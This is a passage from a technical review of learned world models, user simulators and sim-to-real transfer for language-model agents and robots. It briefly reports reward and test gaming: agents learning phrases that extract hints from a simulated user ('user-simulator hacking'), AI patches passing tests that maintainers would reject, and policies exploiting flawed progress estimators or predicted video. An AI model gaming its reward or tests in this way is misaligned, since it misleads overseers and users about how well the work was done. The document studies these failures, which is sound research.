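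| Imitation of recordings | 20,000 | 33.3% | 67.2% | 6.3% |
| Reinforcement learning in the original environment | 80,000 | 64.2% | 69.5% | 6.4% |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 62.5% | 63.9% | 11.8% |
| DreamGym, then the original environment | 5,000 | 70.2% | 70.9% | 12.2% |

On WebShop, agents trained on DreamGym's generated experience nearly matched agents trained on 80,000 real steps. On ALFWorld, they did worse than agents trained by plain imitation. DreamGym had its largest relative advantage on WebArena, because that environment is hard to reset and slow to run, which held back training in it. Success rates there remained low, between 9% and 15% (the paper's text mentions rates above 30%, but its table contradicts this).

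DreamGym learned from recordings of the original environments, so the zero in the third row counts only the agent's own steps in them. Those environments are also imitations of shops, homes and websites, so the experiment shows transfer from a learned simulator to a hand-built one, but not yet to a live website.

### Simulated users and real people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated customers of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, with 451 people. GPT-5.2 was the agent with both kinds of customer, on the same 165 airline and shop tasks. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose language models that played the customer, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. That 14-point gap is the largest among 31 simulators, so chance probably accounts for part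 of it.

The simulated users wrote longer and more polite messages than people did, and gave more details at once. When GPT-4o played the user, 1% of messages were short, compared with 29% for people, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. The people were paid to play a customer from written instructions, so someone trying to recover their own money might be even less patient.

An agent's average success rate can be similar with simulated and real users even when its success rates on some groups of tasks differ widely. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 shop tasks, three at each of six success rates with a simulated user, from 0% to 100%. The simulated average was therefore 50%, and the agent scored 45.2% with participants in the United States. But on the tasks where it had always failed with the simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people,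 and on the tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Some of the difference on the tasks it had always failed is a selection effect, because an agent can fail a task five times out of five by bad luck and do better when it repeats the task.

The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), and tests with the simulated user predicted its success less accurately for the African American Vernacular English speakers. Testing with a single simulated user does not reveal such differences.

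*Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) found almost no gap between an agent's performance with simulated and real users. The agent was trained to look for an object and could ask the user which one they meant. It completed 29 of 50 tasks with a simulated user and 27 with a real one, although the real user's replies averaged 4 words and the simulated user's averaged 30. Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a gap as large as the one Zhou and colleagues found.

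These comparisons concern testing, but training can widen the gap because the agent adapts to its simulated user. It can, for example, learn phrases that draw extra hints from one model. *LOGIGEN* (2026) calls this "user-simulator hacking". When the simulated user's replies were nearly deterministic, the agent's training reward kept rising while its results with other user models fell. More random replies prevented the decline, much as a higher temperature helped Ha and Schmidhuber's Take Cover controller.

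An agent's adaptation to its simulated user doesn't always last. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained one agent with a small simulated user and another with a larger one. After four passes through the tasks, each agent did better than the other with the simulated user it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, this pattern had disappeared. Each agent was trained only once, so either result could be chance.

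### Success checks that users would dispute

τ-bench computes the reward by comparing the final database with the expected one. When Zhou and colleagues asked their participants whether the agent had succeeded, they rated 33% of the conversations that passed this check as failures or only partial successes, and 70.6% of those that failed it as successes. With the 63.6% pass rate, these figures imply that the check passed about 62% of the conversations that participants considered successful and about 66% of the others, so the reward was almost unrelated to the participants' ratings.

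Customers' opinions are also an imperfect measure of the agent's performance, because a customer can't see the database and may be pleased with an agent that broke the shop's rules or changed the wrong record. The benchmark also has known faults in its tasks and checks. A reward for this work would need to cover both the database record and the customer's experience.

In programming, the check is usually a set of automated tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 patches written by AI agents, without knowing who had written them. The maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that the projects had already adopted, so METR adjusted for this strictness. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches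 that passed the tests. Some had poor style, while others broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

The agents were from 2024 and 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback, so the result doesn't establish a limit on what agents can do. But training with these tests as the only reward would reinforce the rejected patches as strongly as the good ones.

### Predicting the winner instead of the run

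Some agents write machine-learning programs, run each one and improve the best. A run can take hours, so developers have tried using a language model to predict which of two programs would score higher. Lee and colleagues propose a "world reward model" that takes the task and both programs as input and outputs only the probability that each would score higher, without describing the run.

Their main argument is that a predicted run contains no new evidence. The language model computes the run from the task and code it already has, so a choice based on the run can't beat the best possible direct choice from those inputs. This argument is about ideal decision rules, but reasoning through a run may still help a real network get closer to the ideal.

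A score predicted from a simulated run also combines the error that builds up over the stages with any error in judging the simulated result. Predicting the score directly introduces only one error, which doesn't build up over stages but isn't necessarily smaller than the other two combined.

A simulator can fit its training logs as well as its design allows and still lead to the wrong choice. In a constructed example, program A succeeds 80% of the time and program B 30%. Each log has one entry for success and ten irrelevant entries, which are positive 10% of the time for A and 90% for B. A model that can learn only one rate per program fits the logs best with a rate of (0.8 + 10 × 0.1)/11, or about 0.16, for A and about 0.85 for B. Choosing the program with the higher rate therefore always selects B, the worse one. Training the same kind of model on only the success entry leads to A being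 chosen.

Lee and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model on 5,000 pairs of programs that had been run. On 12,438 other pairs from the same 26 tasks, the model chose correctly 79.4% of the time, compared with 54.5% before this training and 53% to 62% for general-purpose language models. Its accuracy was 71.5% on pairs in which both programs were new. On 91 pairs from a separate collection, each judged in both orders, it scored 70.3% and a general-purpose model scored 63.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

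This comparison mixes two causes, since the general-purpose models were not trained on these results. A fairer test of the central claim would be to train two models on the same data, one to predict the runs and one to predict the winners.

The trained model cut the average time per task by a factor of 4.4 to 7.5 when used inside three existing agents. Average scores changed by at most 0.01 for two agents and rose from 0.527 to 0.607 for the third. Each figure comes from one run on each of ten tasks, and a lower score is better on three of those tasks, so the averages are a weak measure of quality. A selector that was right on only 56% of pairs produced lower average scores for all three agents.

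### Which remedies carry over

The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that synthetic environments are simpler and narrower than the real world, so agents can learn behaviour that works only there. Varying the environment, the counterpart of domain randomisation, helped in *LOGIGEN*. Adding real interaction also works for language-model agents, as DreamGym's gain from 5,000 real steps shows. Software has an advantage over physics, because a developer who can obtain a private copy of the real program has an exact simulator of it.

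People are harder to simulate than physical systems because system identification can adjust a few numbers, such as friction, but there is no such number for patience. Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulator's instructions to reflect how their participants had behaved. Some features of its messages became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The closest equivalent to system identification is to train the simulator on human conversations. *MIMESIS* (2026) does this and adds 13 realistic patterns of behaviour. Agents trained with its simulator outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with nine user models that were not used in training either group. This held for all nine, but they were all language models and may share habits that people lack.

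Guarantees based on smoothness also have no obvious counterpart for language-model agents. A robot can usually still grip a mug that is one millimetre out of place, but one wrong digit in a booking number identifies a different passenger. Real-world practice is also harder to arrange, because GRPO needs several attempts from the same starting point and a real customer won't repeat the same complaint for each one.

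## The dispute over planning with learned models

Every remedy for a model's errors requires extra data, computation or caution, and some researchers prefer not to use a model at all. Others expect learned models to become the main way robots acquire skills. Part of the disagreement is about what "planning" means. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) defines it as any computation that improves an agent's predictions or behaviour without new data. This definition covers both training a policy on a model's rollouts and searching for an action when the agent must act, although the evidence for the two differs.

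### The case for learned models

Richard Sutton has argued for learned models since he presented Dyna in 1990. A policy is tied to one task, but a model of how mugs slide and tip is as useful for pouring as for putting mugs on shelves. Van Hasselt and colleagues criticize planning with learned models but accept that models may carry knowledge between tasks in ways that policies and value estimates can't. A model also lets an agent predict the results of a risky action before taking it.

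Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, put a world model at the centre of his 2022 design for autonomous machines. As Zidan and colleagues summarise it, the model estimates what the agent can't observe about the present and predicts the futures that would follow from imagined actions. LeCun's model predicts an internal representation instead of pixels. Danijar Hafner's Dreamer programs apply a similar idea by training a policy on rollouts in a learned representation.

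Learned models can also use video that contains no rewards or motor commands. Jim Fan of NVIDIA calls this approach "Simulation 2.0" because nobody has to write the physics by hand. He argues that wear, safety, resets and time hold back learning on real machines. The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training* describes his team's model, which first trained on 44,000 hours of first-person video. A network inferred a code for what changed between frames, and this code replaced the missing commands. The team then adapted the model to a particular robot.

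According to the same article, DreamDojo's video stays stable for over a minute. Stable video can still show the wrong outcome. In the WorldOracle tests, DreamDojo's score over whole recordings was little more than half its score over the first 30 seconds.

### The case against them

Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that many agents without a learned model already have something close to one. In experience replay, the agent stores each step as a state, an action, a reward and a next state. The training program later draws stored steps at random for further updates. This is planning by their definition, because it uses more computation but no new data.

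If a learned model reproduced every stored step perfectly, and the program used it only for stored states and actions, the updates would be identical to those from replay. A model with errors should therefore do no better than replay when used this way, and it takes more computation. Replay also can't introduce a false next state, because every stored step really happened.

As van Hasselt and colleagues acknowledge, the argument is limited because replay contains no outcomes for actions the agent never tried. MBPO starts its rollouts from stored states but chooses actions with the current policy, so replay can't supply the same steps.

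Planning with a learned model also adds a source of error, and the model is difficult to learn. Jiang notes that a model-free method learns to predict an action or a single value, whereas a model may have to predict a whole image.

Sergey Levine, a roboticist, objects to substitutes for real data in general. His 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI* compares simulators, human videos and hand-held grippers to sporks, which do the job of a spoon and a fork, but neither well. He argues that a robot can learn from a substitute only the behaviour that carries over to the real machine. Less carries over as networks get better at distinguishing the substitute from the real thing, and hiding the differences from a network makes the network weaker. He does accept using substitute data to supplement real data.

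Levine made a related point in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that synthetic experience an agent makes for itself "doesn't allow you to learn more about the world". It lets the agent rehearse and compare alternatives, but new information has to come from outside. This applies fully to a model trained on the robot's own recordings. DreamDojo gets outside information from human video, so the disagreement there is about how much of it helps a robot.

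Levine also said that the best source of synthetic experience is probably a very good learned model, because it may capture more fine detail than equations written by a person. So he disagrees with Fan mainly about what has to come first.

Both sides have commercial interests. NVIDIA sells the processors that run large video models, and DreamDojo builds on its Cosmos models. LeCun is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which he co-founded in December 2025 to develop world models. It raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, with NVIDIA among the investors. Levine co-founded Physical Intelligence, which trains robots largely on real robot data. DeepMind has employed people on both sides. Van Hasselt and his co-authors worked there, and Hafner later developed Dreamer there.

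### Do models save data?

In theory, a model of the right form can greatly reduce the data needed. Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, studied systems whose next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise. The task was to estimate a given controller's long-run cost from T recorded steps.

The model-based method estimates the matrix that turns each state into the next and calculates the costs from it. The model-free method fits the cost function directly. For a state made of n numbers, and for a simple family of systems, the expected squared errors behave like

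model-based: at most a constant × n²/T

model-free: at least a constant × n³/T

The model-free method therefore needs about n times as much data to reach the same accuracy. For a robot whose state has 24 numbers, that is a factor of about 24, ignoring constants. One reason is that each recorded step provides n equations for fitting the model, one for each number in the next state, but only one for the model-free method.

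Tu and Recht also compared methods for finding a good controller. In a special case where actions carry no penalty and can cancel the state completely, the model-based method again needed less data, by several factors of the number of states and actions. Both results apply as the amount of data grows without limit, and both use a model that is linear, like the real system.

The gap can be far larger in other problems. *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) constructs a family of tasks with H steps each. A model-based algorithm that knows the family finds a nearly optimal policy after a number of attempts that grows only as a power of H. A model-free algorithm needs a number that grows about as fast as 2^H, which is about a billion when H = 30. With fewer attempts, it has at least a one-in-three chance of losing more than half of the largest possible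 return on some task in the family.

The tasks have a structure that only the model-based algorithm can use. Each state consists of many variables, and each variable depends on just one variable from the step before. With 20 steps, 20 variables of four values each and two actions, a model with this structure has 12,800 probabilities to learn, compared with about 3.5 quadrillion if each variable could depend on all the variables from the step before. Sun and colleagues define a model-free algorithm as one that receives a state only through the scores that its candidate policies or value functions assign to that state, and these scores can hide the structure.

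This result holds only under strong conditions. The set of candidate models must include the true one, which is stricter than requiring the right value function to be among the candidates. Sun and colleagues also show that a model-free algorithm can avoid the limit if it has a richer set of functions. They report that earlier work found almost no gap between model-based and model-free methods when an algorithm can keep a separate entry for every state. A video model of a kitchen meets none of these conditions exactly, so the theorem can't be used to predict how much data it would save.

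*The Benefits Of Model-based Generalization In Reinforcement Learning* (2022) addresses the replay argument by proving that learning a model first can rule out more of the possible value functions than learning values straight from the data. Suppose a robot has pushed a mug from each of the first five positions on a shelf, and every push moved it one position. If the model learns this rule, it predicts that five more pushes will move the mug from position 5 to position 10, where the reward is. Replay alone has no stored step beyond position 6, so the values there depend on how the value network extrapolates. The model keeps this advantage only while the rule holds, which it no longer does when a push sends the mug off the end of the shelf.

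The best-known practical comparison used 26 Atari games. Kaiser and colleagues had introduced SimPLe, which learns to predict a game's images and trains a policy only on those predictions. SimPLe seemed to need much less play than Rainbow DQN, a model-free algorithm with replay. Van Hasselt and colleagues then reran Rainbow with settings suited to limited data.

| | SimPLe | Retuned Rainbow DQN |
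|---|---|---|
| Steps played in each game | 102,400 | 100,000 |
| Predicted or replayed steps used in training | 15.2 million | 3.2 million |
| Source of those steps | Learned video model | Stored experience |

After retuning, Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score at 70,000 steps and was about 25% ahead by 100,000. Its original settings were meant for 50 million steps. With those settings, it started learning only after 20,000 steps, a fifth of the budget here, and then learned once every four steps. The retuned version started after 1,600 steps and learned after each one. It also added up rewards over 20 steps instead of 3 before relying on its own value estimate. SimPLe's earlier lead was therefore largely due to Rainbow's poor tuning.

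Rainbow won on 17 of the 26 games. A fair coin would give at least 17 heads in 26 tosses about 8% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence that Rainbow is better. The comparison does show that using a model this way, with this amount of data, had no clear advantage over replay.

Later programs did far better with the same two hours of play. EfficientZero (Ye et al., 2021), which searches with a learned model before every move, reached a mean of 194% of the human score and a median of 109%. BBF (Schwarzer et al., 2023), which is model-free, reached a mean of about 225% and a median of about 92%. Each program leads on one measure, so the Atari results no longer favour either approach.

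Although BBF is called "model-free", it resembles model-based methods in that its network trains partly by predicting its own future internal representations. BBF never uses those predictions to choose actions. Much of the benefit of a model may therefore come from learning to predict rather than from searching or practising in it.

### Do models limit final performance?

Practitioners often say that model-based methods learn faster than model-free methods but end up performing worse. Tu and Recht describe this rule of thumb and its usual explanation, that a wrong model biases the policy however long training continues. Their theorem can't test the rule because the model they analyze has the right form, so its bias disappears with enough data.

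Van Hasselt and colleagues observed the effect in a small maze of four connected rooms. The program drew a recorded state, used a learned model to predict what would happen next, and updated the recorded state's value. In a version of the maze where 20% of moves went in a random direction, this method never reached the best policy. They suggest this was because the model drew the next state and the reward independently, so the two sometimes contradicted each other. In the version without randomness, the same method caught up with replay after 2,000 episodes.

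They also ran the model backwards to predict which state and action could have led to a recorded state, and updated the value of that imagined predecessor. If the model is wrong, the update may affect a state that never occurs. Learning was faster with backward planning than with forward planning in both mazes, though in the maze without randomness, backward planning's final performance was slightly worse than replay's.

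A model can also make learning break down completely. Suppose a program estimates the value of state A as w and of state B as 2w, and every reward is zero, so the correct w is 0. It moves its estimate for each state towards 0.99 times its estimate for the next one. If it always starts from A and the model always predicts B, each update changes w by

α × (0.99 × 2w − w) = 0.98αw

where α is the size of the learning step. With α = 0.1, w grows by 9.8% each time and is more than 11,000 times larger after 100 updates. An update that started from B would pull w back down, but the program never makes one, because B isn't among the recorded states.

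The cause is a mismatch between the states where updates start and the states they lead to. Van Hasselt and colleagues stress that it can occur even with the true dynamics. The edge-of-reach failures that Sims and colleagues later found with simulated robots have a similar cause. Replaying whole episodes evenly provably avoids it, at least when values are linear in the state's features, as here. The proof doesn't cover Rainbow, which uses a neural network and replays some steps more often than others. SimPLe was stable in practice.

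*Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) gives larger-scale evidence that generated data can do harm. MBPO beats the model-free algorithm SAC on the simulated robots of OpenAI Gym, a standard set of tasks. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested it on the DeepMind Control Suite, which has similar robots and the same physics engine, and found that adding the model's rollouts made learning significantly worse on most tasks. MBPO is built on SAC, so the comparison isolates the effect of the generated data unusually well.

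The same two researchers later traced the failures to how the model was trained. State changes and rewards had very different scales, which led MBPO to underestimate values, and the model predicted the next state in an unsuitable form. With both problems corrected, MBPO beat SAC on five of seven tasks where it had struggled. Researchers had not noticed the harm while they tested mainly on Gym.

The strongest evidence against a general limit is DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. It learns to encode its observations and trains its policy on imagined rollouts of about 15 steps, each starting from stored experience. Using the same settings for every task, it outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, from robot control to video games. It was also the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without recordings of human play,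 which requires a long chain of steps such as making successively better tools.

DreamerV3 uses short rollouts and continually corrects its model with data from its latest policy. Such data are easy to collect in a game, where a failed attempt does no damage.

Dreamer 4, released later in 2025, learned Minecraft entirely from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and practised only inside its world model. It obtained diamonds, which no agent trained purely on recordings had done before, but in only 0.7% of attempts. Most of what its world model learned could come from video without recorded actions, which supports Fan's claim about video.

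These studies also measure different things. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil compare one algorithm with and without generated data, while Hafner's team compares whole systems that differ in their networks, losses and settings. DreamerV3 can therefore perform extremely well even if generated data harms another algorithm, and its scores don't show how much its learned model contributes.

### Planning at the moment of choice

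Van Hasselt and colleagues are more favourable to using a model to choose actions than to using it to generate training data. Suppose a model wrongly predicts a shortcut through a wall. If the agent trains on the prediction, the false shortcut raises its value estimates. If the agent only uses the prediction to choose its next move, it walks to the wall, fails to get through, and records a real step that can correct the model. In their four-room maze, searching further ahead reduced the total number of steps the agent needed. This advantage depends on mistakes being harmless, as they are in a maze, whereas a mistake near a mug at the edge of a shelf could break it.

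Dreamer does the opposite, training on its model's predictions and then acting without searching. The approach favored by the leading critics of 2019 and that of Dreamer, the best-known model-based program, therefore differ more on when to use a model than on whether to learn one.

Robotics researchers now face the same choice with world-action models (WAMs). NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* defines a WAM as a policy that starts from a pretrained video or world model and predicts both how the scene will change and which actions to take. A vision-language-action model (VLA) usually starts from a network trained on images and text, and has to learn from robot data how words correspond to movements. A video model has already learned much about how scenes change, so it may have less to learn from robot data.

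Some WAMs first generate a video of the task, then infer the actions that would produce it. Others predict the images and actions together. The idea dates back at least to UniPi in 2023, but it became popular only recently. The NVIDIA article predicts that WAMs will become the second main type of large robot model, and that a hybrid of the two types will eventually dominate. NVIDIA develops both types, so it stands to gain whichever succeeds.

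Generating video before every movement is slow, and a robot that takes one second to do it can't react to a mug that has started to slip. *Fast-WAM* (2026) tested whether the video is needed. Its network learns to predict video during training but outputs only actions when it controls the robot. It performed about as well as versions that generated video first, while removing video prediction from training hurt performance much more. This agrees with BBF's success on Atari, where prediction also helped a network that never used it to plan.

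Qian, Chi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *WAM-RL* that prediction quality can still matter when the robot acts. Their actor, the part of the WAM that outputs movements, takes as input the internal representation from which the video model builds its predictions. They used reinforcement learning to train either the actor alone or both the actor and the video model, on two sets of tasks in physics simulators.

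| Training | Short tasks (LIBERO-Object) | Longer task (watering plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 68% | 19% |
| Reinforcement learning of the actor | 78% | 18% |
| Training of both actor and video model | 82% | 22% |

Training the actor alone gave most of the gain on the short tasks. Qian and colleagues conclude that long tasks also require a better video model, because the actor can't correct errors that build up in the predictions. The results on the longer task give little support for this conclusion. The scores were 22% and 19%, both low, and telling them apart reliably would take about 2,800 trials of each method.

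The actor's reward measures how closely the real images match those the video model predicted, so the actor can earn a high reward by faithfully carrying out a bad prediction. Training the video model further on successful attempts reduces this risk. After this training, the model more often predicted that the robot would recover from a failed grasp. Such predictions can help guide a robot, but they would make the model less suitable for testing policies, since it might predict a recovery where the real robot fails.

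Levine regards the choice between these designs as secondary. An agent has to compare what would happen under different actions, and he told Patel that "the key is to figure out how to answer counterfactuals". A simulator predicts what would follow an action, while a value function such as Q(s, a) gives each action a single number. Those numbers are enough to choose between two grips for one task. If the reward changes, the agent has to learn new numbers, but a model of the mug's motion would still apply.

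### Reinforcement learning on real robots

If robots could practise cheaply enough in the real world, they would not need predicted next states for training. The most prominent attempt at such practice is π*0.6, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that Physical Intelligence released in November 2025. The company first trained it on demonstrations and then let it practise on real robots. When it made serious mistakes, people took over by remote control, and their corrections were added to the training data.

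A second network learned to estimate how many steps remained before the task was complete. Suppose it estimates 100 remaining steps, and 20 steps later it estimates 70. The robot has made 30 steps' worth of progress in 20, so the training program labels those actions as good. If the second estimate is 90 instead, the program labels them as bad. The VLA then trains on all the data with these labels as an extra input. When it works on its own, it always receives the "good" label, so it can learn from failures without imitating them.

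Physical Intelligence reports that this more than doubled the number of completions per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. The robots made espresso, folded laundry in homes and assembled cardboard boxes. In one demonstration, a robot made coffee for 13 hours. These are the company's own tests. In the interview *Training General Robots for Any Task*, two of its researchers present learning from experience as the way to go beyond imitation. The interview appears on the website of Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors.

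Every next state in this method is real, so a policy can't exploit errors in predicted motion, but it can still exploit errors in the network that estimates progress. If that network scores a crumpled shirt as nearly folded, the program labels the crumpling as good.

Robots for real-world practice have also become cheaper. Levine told Patel that the research robot he used in 2014 cost $400,000, the arms he later bought for his laboratory cost $30,000 each, and Physical Intelligence's arms cost about $3,000. Resets and supervision still take people's time. Clark (2026) describes ENPIRE in *Import AI 463*, a system in which AI coding agents run the experiments. The system judges whether each attempt succeeded and resets the scene itself, while the agents study the failures and rewrite the training code. This kind of automation would weaken Fan's argument about resets, though it wouldn't prevent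 a robot from breaking things.

Real-world reinforcement learning was still far from standard in 2026. Levine wrote in the abstract of a talk that year, *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, that most robot learning systems still relied mainly on demonstrations.

The published results don't show whether practice in a model adds anything to practice on the robot, because Physical Intelligence did not compare its method with training in a video model. In the closest comparison, Zhu and colleagues used a physics simulator in place of the real world and found that practice in a video model raised success far more than direct reinforcement learning did. But their direct method, GRPO, normally uses each batch of attempts briefly and then discards it. A method that stores and reuses its attempts, as Physical Intelligence's does, would be a stronger baseline, just as the retuned Rainbow was for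 SimPLe.

Combining real attempts with generated ones may work best. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, real attempts could account for most of the improvement, and generated ones added to it. World-Gymnast also improved real-world performance on some tasks through practice in a video model.

Some roboticists think Levine overestimates how much real data a robot needs. Eric Jang, who led AI work at the robot maker 1X, once believed home robots would require millions of hours of remote-controlled operation in customers' houses. He now thinks a network can learn most of what it needs from a broad substitute, such as video that people film as they work, and then learn control from a small amount of data from the robot itself. A reader of Levine's essay similarly objected that real data is obviously the best to train on, and that the useful question is how much of it a robot needs. The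 reader gave the example of a tennis player, who can develop most skills in drills before facing strong opponents.

Experiments with VLAs give some support to both views. Adding human video improved performance in new situations, but only once the robot data used in earlier training was diverse enough. This fits Levine's claim that a network has to learn from real experience before it can make good use of substitutes, and Jang's claim that substitutes can then save a large amount of real data.
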